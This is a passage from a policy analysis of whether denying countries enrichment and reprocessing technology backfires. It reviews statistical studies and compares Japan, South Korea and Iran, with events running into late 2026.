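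Andrew Coe, a third reviewer, disputes Miller's view that rewards work less well than sanctions. A reward for stopping and a punishment for continuing both make stopping more attractive relative to continuing, so Coe expects either to work if it is credible and large enough. He thinks France and Pakistan ignored American inducements because both expected to receive them whatever they did. Sanctions have the same weakness if they continue after a state has complied. In a commentary on how to keep sanctions useful, Miller (2019) recommends prompt and meaningful relief, and suggests that Washington sometimes also lift sanctions unrelated to the nuclear dispute.

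None of this shows directly that denial works. A sanction threatens a country's trade, aid or protection, while denial withholds the technology itself. Miller's finding is mainly evidence that dependence makes the threat of sanctions effective. Complete exclusion would end that dependence, and in his results the threat has little effect on insulated states.

### Whether latency pays

If latency protects the states that have it, a refused state has a reason to build its own plant even when it is offered cheap fuel. Fuhrmann and Tkach tested for this protection by adding latency to an existing model of conflict by Gartzke and Jo, covering 1945 to 2000. Each row of the data is an ordered pair of countries in one year, so possible challenges by China to Japan and by Japan to China are separate observations. The outcome is whether the challenger started a militarized dispute, which can be a threat,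 a display of force or an attack. Fuhrmann and Tkach counted any state without nuclear weapons as latent if it had at least one working enrichment or reprocessing plant.

Using a probit regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, they found that latency reduced a target's risk of a dispute by nearly 40 percent when the other variables were at their averages. This is a relative reduction in the risk from one potential challenger in one year, so a risk of one in a thousand would fall to about six in ten thousand. The result held after they controlled for active weapons programs. Latent states also appeared 77 percent more likely to start disputes themselves, but that effect was no longer statistically significant once they controlled for whether those states were pursuing weapons.

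Fuhrmann and Tkach call these findings preliminary and say the correlation may not be causal. Their caution is warranted, because Canada and the Netherlands are latent states and few people would credit their safety to reprocessing or enrichment plants. Fuhrmann and Tkach also used a very lenient test for latency, under which a laboratory plant counts as much as an industrial one.

Whitlark and Mehta think, based on their own research, that the deterrent benefits of latency may be overstated. They cite Narang's work on nuclear-armed states, which suggests that even a real arsenal deters only if the state adopts a suitable plan for using it. An enrichment plant is unlikely to deter more effectively. But they also expect latency to help a state bargain with allies and rivals, and with Eleonora Mattiacci they found that the United States is more likely to make cooperative overtures to latent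 states whose programs are in the open. Latency might therefore benefit a state through American goodwill even if it never deterred an attack.

In a cross-national analysis, Whitlark and Mehta found that alliances, enduring rivalries and economic capacity drive states toward latency, while domestic energy consumption and worries about access to energy markets generally do not. If states commonly built enrichment plants because they feared for their fuel supplies, one would expect market access to matter. The finding is therefore some evidence against insecure supply as the usual mechanism, but it is limited because a country that can buy all the oil and gas it wants may still have been refused nuclear technology.

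Rivalry could also spread latency from one country to the next. *Reactive Latency* (McKinney 2019), an undergraduate honors thesis, tests with logistic regressions whether states with latent neighbors are more likely to become latent themselves. The association was positive but just short of statistical significance for neighbors with commercial-scale plants, and significant in many but not all models for neighbors with nuclear weapons. The evidence is thin, but if a refused state builds its own plant and a neighbor copies it, the refusal has produced two latent states, and a study of the refused state alone would miss the second.

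### The "danger zone"

Most of these regressions treat latency as something a country either has or lacks. Herzog objects that this puts Iraq and Libya, which never managed to build a bomb, in the same class as far more capable countries. His Nuclear Fuel Cycle Index instead gives each country a total score from 0 to 10, based on eight elements that range from uranium mining to power reactors. Enrichment and reprocessing can each add up to two points, and the other six up to one each. The points depend on both scale and experience, so a pilot enrichment plant that has run for ten years adds 1.4 of the two possible points.

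Herzog scored fourteen countries in important years since the treaty opened for signature. South Africa had 4.4 points in 1982, when it could have tested a bomb. North Korea had 5.5 at its first test in 2006, and India had 6.5 at its first in 1974. Pakistan also had 6.5 in 1990, when the American president first declined to certify that it had no bomb. Iraq, Libya and Syria all scored below 4 when their programs ended. Argentina had 7.2 and Brazil 6.6 when they joined the treaty. Herzog concludes that countries are most likely to build a bomb between 4.4 and 6.5 points, because countries below that range lack the means and those above it have already passed up many chances.

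He suggests that South Korea might become less of a risk if it had larger, commercial fuel-cycle plants, because these would tie it more closely to the world nuclear market. He also suggests that it may be worth helping Iran through the zone under strict inspection. On this view, a supplier that refuses further help can leave a country stuck at the most dangerous level.

The index gives little support to this argument for access. Herzog compares chosen cases and runs no regression. The zone's limits are the lowest and highest scores of the five countries that succeeded, using the earliest year he scored for each. Brazil exceeds the upper limit by a tenth of a point. Countries may also reach high scores because suppliers trusted them and sold them more. If so, helping a distrusted country to the same score wouldn't give it the same intentions. The lower limit is better supported, since no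 country can build a bomb without the material.

### What the data leave out

The number of observations in these studies can overstate how much evidence there is. A dataset of country pairs has a very large number of rows, but they describe only 31 latent countries and ten that built weapons. Japan, for example, appears once for each possible challenger in each year. Fuhrmann and Tkach adjust their margins of error for repeated observations of the same pair, but this does not fully account for the same target appearing in many pairs. The small sample is more obvious in the sanctions record, which has 22 cases. Reclassifying two of them from failure to success would raise the success rate from 14 to 23 percent.

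Judgments about intent can also affect the results. If researchers have coded countries as wanting the bomb when they had little desire for it, as Levite argues, controls will look more effective than they were. The effect of controls will be understated if suppliers mostly refused countries that were already determined to carry on.

A more basic problem for the backfire claim is that the latency dataset records foreign help that countries received, but not help that suppliers refused. A plant built without help may belong to a country that was refused it or to one that never asked. The dataset also begins with construction, so it omits cases where a government gave up after a refusal, before building anything.

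The statistics are therefore least informative about whether denial makes a state try harder. Whitlark and Mehta's results suggest that security usually matters more than energy supply, but they can't show what effect a particular refusal had. The findings on assistance, on balance, suggest that denial doesn't leave a state more capable, at least when the help denied is with enrichment and reprocessing. The plant counts are most useful for assessing total spread. They rule out a large increase in the number of latent countries after controls tightened, but they can't show whether open sale would have produced more or fewer. The conflict studies address the danger of latency directly, and they reach different conclusions about whether it makes the state that has it safer.

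To get better evidence on effort, researchers would list the governments that asked for an enrichment or reprocessing plant and record which ones suppliers refused. They would then follow both groups for twenty or thirty years, including the governments that lost interest. They would still need the diplomatic records of particular countries to learn why suppliers refused.

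## Japan and South Korea: two allies with different fuel-cycle rights

Japan and South Korea both depend on American protection, run large fleets of reactors, are within range of North Korean missiles, and ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the mid-1970s. But the United States has allowed Japan to reprocess spent fuel and enrich uranium, and for about fifty years it has refused to let South Korea do either. Few other pairs come as close to showing how access and refusal affect similar countries.

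Under Section 123 of the US Atomic Energy Act, a country must sign an agreement on the use of American reactors or fuel before buying them. These "123 agreements" usually require the buyer to get American consent, which Washington can refuse, before enriching or reprocessing material covered by the agreement.

### How Japan got its consent

In December 1967 Prime Minister Eisaku Sato told parliament that Japan would not possess nuclear weapons, make them or allow them into the country. Around the same time, his cabinet's research office commissioned a secret study from a group of scholars. In two parts, finished in 1968 and 1970, the scholars concluded that Japan could make a small number of plutonium bombs, but that they would be expensive, would isolate the country, and would do little to protect a population crowded into a few cities. In a 1969 paper, Foreign Ministry planners recommended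 that Japan go without nuclear weapons for the time being but keep the economic and technical potential to make them. This is the clearest documentary evidence that some officials wanted a hedge, though it was only a planning paper.

Japan signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in February 1970 and ratified it in June 1976. Some members of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party wanted to keep the option of building nuclear weapons, but officials and power companies also feared that inspectors would treat Japan more harshly than Western Europe, so the delay is weak evidence of an interest in weapons.

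Japan built its first reprocessing plant, at Tokai, with French engineering help. When the plant was ready to start in 1977, President Jimmy Carter had just deferred commercial reprocessing in the United States and wanted other countries to do the same. The United States had supplied much of the fuel that became Japan's spent fuel, so he could hold up the plant. The Japanese government argued that the country had almost no energy resources of its own. In September the two governments agreed that Japan could reprocess up to 99 tonnes of fuel in a two-year trial and would postpone a plant for converting the plutonium. The United States later extended the arrangement several times.

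Japan's 1988 agreement with the United States replaced case-by-case permissions with advance consent for thirty years. It let Japan reprocess American-origin fuel in listed plants and enrich American-origin uranium to just under 20 percent. Since 2018 the agreement has continued automatically, although either side can end it with six months' notice.

Access explains Japan's enrichment capability less well. European governments kept the leading centrifuge designs secret, and Japanese engineers developed their own. A commercial plant opened in 1992 at Rokkasho, a village in the northern prefecture of Aomori. 浅石 (2026), who leads a group of plaintiffs suing to stop the fuel-cycle plants there, lists its annual capacity as 450 tonnes of separative work, the standard measure of enrichment effort, reduced from 1,500. That would supply three or four large reactors. Producing 25 kilograms of highly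 enriched uranium from natural uranium takes roughly five tonnes of separative work, so on paper the plant could produce about ninety such quantities a year. Japan would have to rearrange the centrifuges in front of inspectors and accept the consequences.

### Plutonium at home and abroad

Japan owned about 44.4 tonnes of separated plutonium at the end of 2024, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Status of plutonium management in Japan in 2024* (2025), but only 8.6 tonnes of it were in Japan. JAIF, the Japanese nuclear industry's association, puts 21.7 tonnes of the rest in Britain and 14.1 in France, which reprocessed Japanese fuel under contract.

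By the end of 2025 the domestic stock had risen to 9.9 tonnes and the foreign stock had fallen to 34.5 tonnes. These figures come from Dai Huaicheng of the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association, who cites a Japanese report in 1news.az's *Beijing sounds the alarm over Tokyo's nuclear potential*. Dai has an interest in making Japan look dangerous, but the numbers are plausible. JAIF reports that Japan recovered no new plutonium in 2025, and the Japan Atomic Energy Commission (2026) records a shipment of 32 fuel assemblies from France that November, which would explain the shift.

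At the IAEA's figure of eight kilograms for a first bomb, the plutonium held in Japan would be enough for about 1,200 bombs. Some of it is in reactor fuel and would first need to be chemically separated. It also comes from power reactors, which makes it harder to use in a weapon than plutonium made for that purpose. Japan's Cabinet Office, in *The Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (2026), stresses that all of the country's nuclear material is under IAEA safeguards. Nearly four-fifths of Japan's total plutonium is also out of its immediate reach, because Japan bought reprocessing from foreign plants and left the separated plutonium there. Those purchases added much less to Japan's latent capability than its own reprocessing plant at Tokai did.

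The much larger reprocessing plant at Rokkasho still doesn't operate. Construction began in 1993, and Jiji Press' *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant* (2026) reports 27 postponements of the completion date, which is now the end of March 2027. Aomori's governor said in May 2026 that the plant "will definitely be delayed" again, while the central government said the date stood. In June, Kansai Electric Power also kept to the target but expected the amended application to take another three or four months to prepare (*使用済燃料対策ロードマップの進捗状況について*, 2026). Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited, the plant's operator, was still preparing it in late July, according to its *再処理工場のしゅん工に向けた進捗状況* (2026).

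If the plant does start, it may produce plutonium faster than Japan can use it. The operator plans to produce the first 0.6 tonnes in the second half of fiscal 2027 and 3.2 tonnes a year by fiscal 2030, as summarized in the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New provisional operation plan for Rokkasho* (2026). Only four reactors can currently burn fuel made from the plutonium, and together they would use about 2.1 tonnes a year, according to the Japan Atomic Energy Commission's *使用済燃料再処理等実施中期計画の変更について*. The commission expects a total stock of 45.0 tonnes at the end of fiscal 2028. The anti-nuclear group Gensuikin gives the permitted ceiling as 47.3 tonnes in its *基調報告* (2026). With production at 3.2 tonnes a year and use at 2.1, Japan would reach that ceiling in about two years and would then have to slow the plant or find more reactors.

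### Whether Japan is hedging

Narang classes Japan as an insurance hedger, and the 1969 planning paper supports this. Jacques Hymans attributes the same plants to domestic politics. In his account, ministries, power companies, regulators and prefectural governments can all block a change in nuclear policy, so Japan would find it hard to abandon reprocessing and even harder to use it for military purposes. Aomori Prefecture, for example, accepted spent fuel on the understanding that it could send the fuel back if reprocessing did not go ahead. When the government considered phasing out nuclear power in 2012, Rokkasho's village assembly demanded that the fuel be removed if reprocessing ended, and the government kept the reprocessing policy.

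Rokkasho's history fits Hymans's account better. A government that wanted only the option of a bomb would not need a plant designed to reprocess 800 tonnes of fuel a year, since Tokai was large enough. The delays are weaker evidence, because a government that is hedging can wait if it already has several tonnes of plutonium at home. Both accounts may be partly right. Officials in 1969 may have wanted an option, which companies and prefectures may later have preserved for their own reasons.

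Levite and Dalton found little public evidence that Japan has an active plan. This weighs against calling it a threshold state, because their definition also requires preparations to turn the material into a usable weapon. Japan could still be hedging in a looser sense by keeping its plants and specialists. Levite and Dalton estimate that Japan could build a weapon within months, but if Hymans is right, that estimate covers only the engineering, and a political decision could take far longer.

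The current review of Sato's three principles is mostly about American weapons. Xinhua's *Senior Japanese official calls for allowing nuclear weapons into Japan in emergencies* (2026), a Chinese state news agency report relaying Japanese media, says the ruling Liberal Democratic Party and its coalition partner began working-level talks on 10 November 2026 about revising Japan's main security documents. The government was inclined to leave the principles as they are but add an exception allowing nuclear weapons into Japan in an emergency. The idea goes back to 2010, when the foreign minister, Katsuya Okada, told parliament that a government might one day have to let an American ship carrying such weapons into port. *日本考慮增加緊急例外條款 允許美國核動力艦艇停靠港口加強核威懾* (洪, 2026), citing the Sankei newspaper, reports that an official Japanese review found that the United States had never read the third principle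 as covering port calls or transit, and that Japan had tacitly accepted this during the Cold War.

Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi criticized the third principle in a 2024 book but wrote that Japan should keep the first two, according to Okaz's *بعد 81 عاماً على كارثة هيروشيما وناجازاكي.. اليابان أمام معضلة نووية جديدة*. An emergency exception would tie Japan more closely to American weapons without bringing it closer to having its own. It might even weaken the case for a Japanese bomb if it made the American guarantee more convincing. Dai thinks the Takaichi cabinet wants to build up Japan's own nuclear potential, but the proposed exception is poor evidence for that. Nuclear-powered submarines, also on the coalition's agenda, deserve more attention because they could give Japan a military reason to hold nuclear fuel.

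### The plant South Korea did not get

South Korea began its nuclear weapons program before it had been refused any nuclear technology. President Park Chung-hee started the program in the early 1970s, after Richard Nixon had told Asian allies to do more for their own defense and withdrawn about 20,000 American troops from Korea. Park's government then negotiated with a French company for a small reprocessing plant that could have separated about 20 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for two bombs. South Korea ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in April 1975, while still pursuing the plant.

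France was willing to sell the reprocessing plant, but Washington opposed the sale. India's 1974 nuclear test had alarmed American officials about reprocessing, and they had found signs of the Korean weapons work. They held up loans for a second power reactor at Kori. Canada, which was selling South Korea a heavy-water reactor, also pressed Seoul to drop the French plant. Ambassador Sneider's warning then put the alliance in question. Seoul gave up the plant in January 1976. A declassified 1978 CIA report concluded that Park Chung-hee suspended the weapons program in December 1976.

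This sequence suggests that fear of punishment ended the deal, since both buyer and seller wanted it and the engineering had hardly begun. A French refusal alone might have sent Seoul to another supplier. The American threat worked because South Korea relied on the United States for troops, weapons and credit. Miller's statistical work links this kind of dependence to successful deterrence.

South Korea also later promised, in a joint declaration with North Korea that took effect in 1992, not to possess enrichment or reprocessing facilities. North Korea made the same promise and broke it, and many South Koreans now regard the declaration as void, but for some years it gave Seoul a reason for restraint besides the American veto.

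In 2004, after accepting broader inspection rules, South Korea told the IAEA about laboratory experiments that it should have declared earlier. Scientists had separated about 0.7 grams of plutonium in the early 1980s, and in 2000 had used lasers to enrich about 0.2 grams of uranium to an average of 10 percent, with a peak of 77 percent. The government said it had not known about the laser work. The IAEA's board expressed serious concern but did not refer the matter to the UN Security Council. The plutonium was less than a ten-thousandth of the amount needed for a bomb, so the experiments are better evidence of surviving skills than of a weapons program. They also show that a country can keep such skills even when it is refused industrial plants.

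### Open calls for latency

The current 123 agreement lets South Korea enrich uranium only below 20 percent, and only with written American consent, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea launches interagency team for U.S. talks on civil uranium enrichment* (2026). Reprocessing also requires approval. Seoul wants standing prior approval for both, much like the approval Japan has had since 1988. It says it wants a stable supply of fuel.

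Levite and Dalton report that many South Korean politicians and some former officials call for "nuclear latency", by which they explicitly mean a capability to develop weapons. In this report's terms, they are calling for a hedge. Oh Se-hoon, then mayor of Seoul, was among the conservatives who made the case in 2025, and supporters often cite Japan as the model. These calls make American consent harder to get because they give a military purpose to fuel-cycle plants that diplomats are requesting for power stations. In January 2025 the US Department of Energy added South Korea to its list of "sensitive" countries. Officials blamed lapses in laboratory security, but many in Seoul suspected that talk of a bomb was the reason.

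After a summit in October 2025 between Presidents Lee Jae Myung and Donald Trump, the two governments nonetheless issued a fact sheet in which the United States promised to support "the process that will lead to" civil enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea. Washington also backed South Korea's plan for nuclear-powered submarines. *S. Korea, US align on nuclear submarines* (Park, 2026) reports that formal talks on carrying out the summit agreements opened in June 2026. By July the working-level talks on enrichment and reprocessing were going more slowly than expected, according to 유 (2026), in *난항 겪는 '한·미 원자력 협상'...신뢰 회복이 관건*, who thought that progress depended on restoring trust. At the end of October an American official still spoke of "a lot of issues" to work through, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. sees scope for nuclear fuel-cycle cooperation with Korea*. Washington has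 so far agreed to the goal in principle, but South Korea still needs its consent to enrich or reprocess.

The submarines might matter as much as the civil plants. Levite and Dalton warn that states can exempt nuclear material from normal safeguards for military uses that the treaty does not ban, such as naval reactors. If South Korea made its own submarine fuel, it could therefore hold enriched uranium under weaker inspection than the fuel for its power stations.

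An agreement that Washington and Riyadh signed in July 2026 has sharpened South Korea's grievance. The two governments will study for two years whether enrichment in Saudi Arabia makes commercial sense, and if it does, an American company may build and run the plant. In Korea JoongAng Daily's *Why Seoul may not get the Saudi nuclear exception*, Thomas Countryman, who led the American side in the last renegotiation with Seoul, calls this the first exception in fifty years and says it opens the door for other supplier countries to make exceptions for their own friends. The Korea Times' *US must end double standard on Korea's nuclear fuel rights* (2026) objects that Washington is offering enrichment to a country with no working power reactor while withholding it from South Korea, which has 26.

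South Korea, however, wants to operate and control its own facility rather than have one on the Saudi terms. If fuel shortages were its only worry, an American-run plant on Korean soil might largely address it. The demand for control suggests that status, commercial ambition or a wish to hedge also matters, though a buyer might reasonably doubt that a supplier with a veto would always deliver.

Bargaining power has also shifted toward Seoul. In 1975 South Korea needed American loans to build a reactor. Now Washington wants to quadruple its own nuclear capacity by 2050, and an American official calls the participation of Korean firms "almost mandatory" (Park 2026, *US official calls Korean firms' participation in nuclear expansion 'almost mandatory'*). A threat like Sneider's would hurt the United States more today. Kim (2026), in *South Korea Has Outgrown Washington's Nuclear Rules*, grants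 that the early limits addressed real proliferation risks but argues that South Korea and the fuel market have since changed.

### How far the comparison holds

The capabilities of Japan and South Korea are evidence against the claim that exclusion backfires. Japan, which had access to the technology, now has tonnes of plutonium at home, an enrichment plant and decades of practice. South Korea has no industrial enrichment or reprocessing plant fifty years after it tried to buy one. Being refused also reduced South Korea's effort for a long time. If Washington had treated South Korea like Japan, the region would probably have two countries with a large latent capability instead of one.

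South Korea's grievance is a real drawback of denial, and Japan's access made it worse by giving South Korea a point of comparison. So far the grievance has led to political pressure but no enrichment or reprocessing plant. It could still lead to one, and denial might look less successful by 2040. The two countries also differ in other ways, so it is hard to attribute the whole result to American decisions.

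| Difference | Japan | South Korea | Problem for the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons work before Washington objected | Studies | An active program | Washington refused the country it had more reason to suspect. |
| The disputed plant | Finished and ready to start | Still to be built | South Korea had less to lose by stopping. |
| Dependence in the 1970s | A major economy with some bargaining power | Reliant on American troops, arms and loans | The same threat might have failed against Japan. |
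| Promises to a neighbor | No ban on fuel-cycle plants | The 1992 declaration | Some of South Korea's restraint had another source. |
| Public opinion | Strong opposition to a Japanese bomb | Recent polls show majorities for a Korean one | Calls for latency might exist even with equal rights. |

The first difference weakens the comparison most, because the suspicion that led to the refusal may also explain why South Koreans still want the option. There would be a better test if Washington granted consent. If the calls for latency faded once South Korea had an inspected plant of its own, resentment of the refusal had probably driven much of the demand. If politicians went on to ask for weapons-related work, the likelier cause would be fear of North Korea or doubt about American protection.

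## Iran: a program built under denial

Iran has been treated somewhat like Japan and, later, somewhat like South Korea. Before 1979 Western companies competed to sell it reactors, and after the revolution most suppliers refused, usually because the United States asked them to. The effects of this refusal are hard to separate from those of the revolution, the war with Iraq and lasting American hostility.

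### From open purchase to the black market

In 1974 Shah Mohammad Reza Pahlavi announced a plan for 23,000 megawatts of nuclear power. The West German company Kraftwerk Union began two reactors at Bushehr, on the Gulf coast, and France's Framatome agreed to build two more. Iran also lent a billion dollars to Eurodif, a French-led enrichment consortium, and took an indirect 10 percent stake, expecting a share of the fuel. The Shah may have wanted more than electricity. He told a French magazine in 1974 that Iran would have nuclear weapons sooner than people thought, although his embassy then denied it. His negotiators also resisted an American veto over reprocessing.

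The revolutionary government ended much of this program itself. It thought the reactors extravagant and cancelled the French contract in 1979, and Kraftwerk Union stopped work when Iran stopped paying. Iran decided to revive the program during the war with Iraq, which began in 1980, but foreign suppliers refused to help. The United States no longer supplied fuel for the research reactor it had built in Tehran. France delivered no Eurodif uranium, and West Germany would not finish the Bushehr plant, which Iraqi aircraft bombed repeatedly.

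American officials also pressed the remaining suppliers. Argentina provided new fuel for the Tehran reactor but dropped a sale of fuel-making equipment in 1992. Russia took over the Bushehr contract in 1995, but President Boris Yeltsin promised Bill Clinton not to sell Iran a centrifuge plant. In 1997 China withdrew from building a uranium conversion plant at Isfahan, and Iran completed it from Chinese drawings.

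By then Iran could buy centrifuge technology without an export license from the network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had worked on Pakistan's bomb. It bought drawings and sample parts in 1987, then more drawings and parts for about 500 centrifuges in the mid-1990s. *Iran's Nuclear Hedging Strategy* (Eisenstadt, 2023) reports that from 1999 to 2003 Iran ran a secret crash program to manufacture nuclear weapons.

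### Exposure, the halt of 2003 and the 2015 deal

In August 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed the enrichment plant that Iran was building at Natanz. The United States invaded Iraq the following March. Eisenstadt thinks that the exposure and the fear of being invaded next persuaded Tehran that building a bomb was riskier than it had assumed. Iran largely stopped the weapons work in October 2003 and agreed with Britain, France and Germany to suspend enrichment. American intelligence agencies concluded in 2007 that Iran had indeed halted the work, mainly in response to international pressure, but was at least keeping open the option of building a bomb.

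The talks with the Europeans broke down in 2005, largely over whether Iran could ever enrich uranium, and Iran restarted enrichment in 2006. The IAEA's board reported Iran to the UN Security Council, which imposed sanctions. In 2009 Western governments revealed a second secret plant, inside a mountain at Fordow. Eisenstadt dates Iran's hedging strategy from that exposure. Building in secret had failed twice, so Iran accumulated enriched uranium under inspection and sometimes paused parts of the program in return for concessions such as sanctions relief or recognition of its "right to enrich". By late 2013 it had installed about 19,000 centrifuges and was enriching some uranium to 20 percent.

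Iran and six powers (Britain, China, France, Germany, Russia and the United States) agreed on the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action in July 2015. Iran accepted these main limits in return for relief from sanctions:

- It could enrich with only 5,060 centrifuges, all of an old model, for ten years.
- It could enrich to no more than 3.67 percent and keep no more than about 200 kilograms of enriched uranium, both for fifteen years.
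- It could not enrich at Fordow for fifteen years.
- It removed the core of a reactor at Arak that could have produced plutonium for weapons.

The deal also prohibited certain work useful for designing a bomb, although Eisenstadt doubts that inspectors could have verified compliance. It opened a supervised channel for Iran to buy nuclear goods legally, replacing part of the denial with controlled access.

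Critics objected that the limits would expire. President Barack Obama conceded in 2015 that by the thirteenth year or so Iran might be able to produce a bomb's worth of material almost immediately. He defended the deal by arguing that it gained more than a decade and that a later president would have at least the same options.

### From the American withdrawal to the war of 2026

President Donald Trump withdrew from the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. Iran stayed within the limits for about another year and then exceeded them in steps. It returned to 20 percent enrichment in January 2021 and reached 60 percent that April, days after an explosion at Natanz that it blamed on Israel. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, has pointed out that no other state without nuclear weapons was enriching to that level.

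On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had violated its safeguards obligations by failing since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared material and sites. Israel attacked Iran the next day, the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June, and the fighting stopped two days later. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency in July, agreed in Cairo in September on a way to resume inspections, and declared that agreement over on 20 November. These dates come from the IAEA's November 2026 report, in a text published by the Iranian news site Tabnak.

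A second and larger war began on 28 February 2026. Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz on 2 March and the United States imposed a naval blockade on 13 April, according to National Herald's *Iran's navy chief signals action against US naval blockade*. The Straits Times' *US seeks free Strait of Hormuz access from Iran* (2026) reports that the war also killed Iran's supreme leader and that his successor has vowed revenge. In July, Trump declared a ceasefire reached in June over, though Holland and Alashray (2026) report in *Trump says US, Iran agree to continue talks but ceasefire over* that the two sides agreed to keep talking.

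The war had no settlement by early December. CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war* reports that Iran's top security official called its seven conditions for reopening the strait non-negotiable, while Trump said he no longer needed a deal and that new Israeli strikes would "make sense". Talks had stalled in November over Iran's enriched uranium. Washington wanted written guarantees that Iran would eliminate its stockpile and never resume enrichment. Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi was willing to discuss the stockpile but not to send it abroad, according to Hindustan Times' *US-Iran nuclear talks hit deadlock over enriched uranium stockpile, military escalation feared*.

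Nobody outside Iran can say with confidence what is left of the nuclear program. The 2025 strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, and inspectors have recently seen only the undamaged power station at Bushehr (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). The IAEA can't verify the location or condition of 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium or 8,599.6 kilograms enriched to lower levels (The Business Times, *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*). It is also "increasingly concerned" about a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, which Iran declared in 2025 and the agency has never inspected (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). Grossi said in June that most people thought the stockpile was still near Isfahan, which would put it close to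 the uninspected plant (The Times of Israel, *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*).

In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years, according to Hurriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. The agency says it can't rule out that Iran has diverted material. This reflects missing information and doesn't show that Iran is building a bomb.

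### Breakout time and what it leaves out

American officials have published estimates of Iran's breakout time for more than a decade. They use the term narrowly, to mean the time needed to produce enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb.

| Date | Situation | American estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2013–2015 | Before the deal took effect | Two to three months |
| 2016–2018 | Deal in force | At least a year |
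| Early 2021 | Iran exceeding the limits | Three to four months |
| February 2023 | Stockpile at 60 percent growing | About twelve days |
| May 2025 | Just before the attacks | Probably less than one week |

The time fell so far mainly because uranium at 60 percent needs little further enrichment to reach weapon grade. Natural uranium has about seven atoms of uranium-235 in every thousand, and enrichment removes the other atoms. In an idealized plant that loses no uranium-235, reaching 4 percent means removing about 825 of the thousand atoms. At 60 percent only about twelve atoms remain, and removing four more brings the uranium to 90 percent. By the usual measure of effort, about 99 percent of the work is done at 60 percent, so a state that stockpiles such material has finished most of the slow part in advance. If enriched further, Iran's stockpile would be enough for about ten bombs by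 the IAEA's yardstick.

Turning that material into weapons that a missile could carry would take longer, and estimates of the extra time vary widely. General Mark Milley, then the top American military officer, told Congress in March 2023 that Iran would need several months after producing the material to make an actual weapon. In June 2025 CNN reported an American intelligence assessment that Iran was up to three years from being able to deliver one to a target. This does not necessarily conflict with the May 2025 estimate of less than a week, which covered only producing the material.

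Iranian officials have encouraged the shorter estimates of how long Iran would need to build a bomb. In February 2024, a television interviewer asked Ali Akbar Salehi, a former head of Iran's atomic agency, whether the country could build one. In his answer, which Levite and Dalton quote, he compared a bomb to a car and said Iran had made the engine and the gearbox, each for its own purpose. He may have been exaggerating for effect. An engineer with every part of a car still has to make the parts work together, and experts inside a program who have never done this often underestimate how difficult it is.

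No breakout estimate published since the attacks deserves much confidence. If Iran can recover its 60 percent enriched uranium and has a small working enrichment plant somewhere, it could probably still make weapon-grade material quickly. Otherwise it would need much longer. Before June 2025 the IAEA inspected Iranian sites almost daily and could have noticed a rush to build a bomb. The strikes probably lengthened the time Iran would need, but they also ended those inspections.

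### Three readings of the record

Iran's leaders say the country learned to rely on itself because foreigners refused to supply it. They have some evidence for this. Eurodif took Iran's money and delivered no uranium, and one supplier after another abandoned contracts under American pressure. In 2009, a plan to exchange Iranian uranium for foreign-made fuel for the Tehran reactor also fell through, and Iran began enriching to 20 percent a few months later. A government with this history would naturally want its own enrichment plant.

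Fear of losing its fuel supply doesn't explain the size or secrecy of Iran's program. Russia agreed in 2005 to supply fuel for Bushehr, but Iran kept building centrifuges even though it had no other power reactor that needed fuel. Its leaders may not have trusted Russia, which delayed the first delivery until the end of 2007. But if fuel had been their only concern, they could have stockpiled Russian fuel for far less money, and Iran had no civil reason to hold hundreds of kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. Iran was also only partly self-reliant, because its first centrifuges copied a design from the Khan network.

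Denial delayed Iran's nuclear electricity by decades, since Bushehr, begun in 1975, first supplied the grid in 2011. It probably delayed enrichment by less. By Fuhrmann's count, Iran took twenty-one years to reach a large plant, seven more than the average successful centrifuge program. Denial didn't cause all of that difference, because Iran also suspended the work for two years and had ordinary engineering trouble. The delay still mattered, because if Russia had sold the centrifuge plant in 1995, Iran might have had a modern one early in the 2000s, along with Russian-trained staff.

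That plant, however, would have been under safeguards from the start. The United States and its partners closed off the legal suppliers, which left Iran with a seller who asked for no inspections. They gained time but lost sight of what Iran was doing until 2002. Denial also became less effective once Iran could make its own centrifuges, and from then on the main checks on the program were negotiation, sabotage and force.

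The third reading is that Iran wanted the option regardless of what suppliers did. The Shah's remarks and his interest in reprocessing predate any serious refusal. Iran first bought from Khan during its war with Iraq, which was using chemical weapons against Iranian troops. Fuel shortages also can't account for a secret program to make warheads. In 2018 Israel seized a large archive of detailed records that Iran had kept long after halting that program. Saddam Hussein's fall in 2003 removed what had probably been the main justification for the work, yet Iran went on to build a hedge, by then directed mainly at the United States and Israel.

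"Whatever suppliers did" is too strong, because Iran's desire for the capability plainly varied. The first revolutionary government gave up most of the Shah's program unprompted, and later governments halted the weapons work in 2003 when the danger seemed too great. The third reading is still the best explanation of why Iran had an enrichment program at all. The refusals explain more about the program's form, including its secrecy and the insistence on enriching at home. Iran is therefore a poor example of a state that began hedging because it was denied technology, and it would probably have had the capability sooner if suppliers had not refused.

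### Limits in return for relief, and pressure alone

Iran's negotiations offer another comparison, because the terms it faced changed several times while the same regime stayed in power.

| Period | What Iran faced | What happened to enrichment |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2003 to mid-2005 | Talks with Europe, with American troops next door | Iran suspended it |
| 2006 to late 2013 | Mounting sanctions, sabotage and failed talks | It grew from one group of 164 centrifuges to about 19,000, and from under 5 to 20 percent |
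| Late 2013 to mid-2019 | Relief in return for limits, until the United States withdrew in 2018 | Iran gave up its 20 percent stockpile and shipped about eleven tonnes of low-enriched material to Russia |
| Mid-2019 to June 2025 | American sanctions, sabotage and failed talks | It reached 60 percent, and the total stockpile grew to over forty times the deal's limit |

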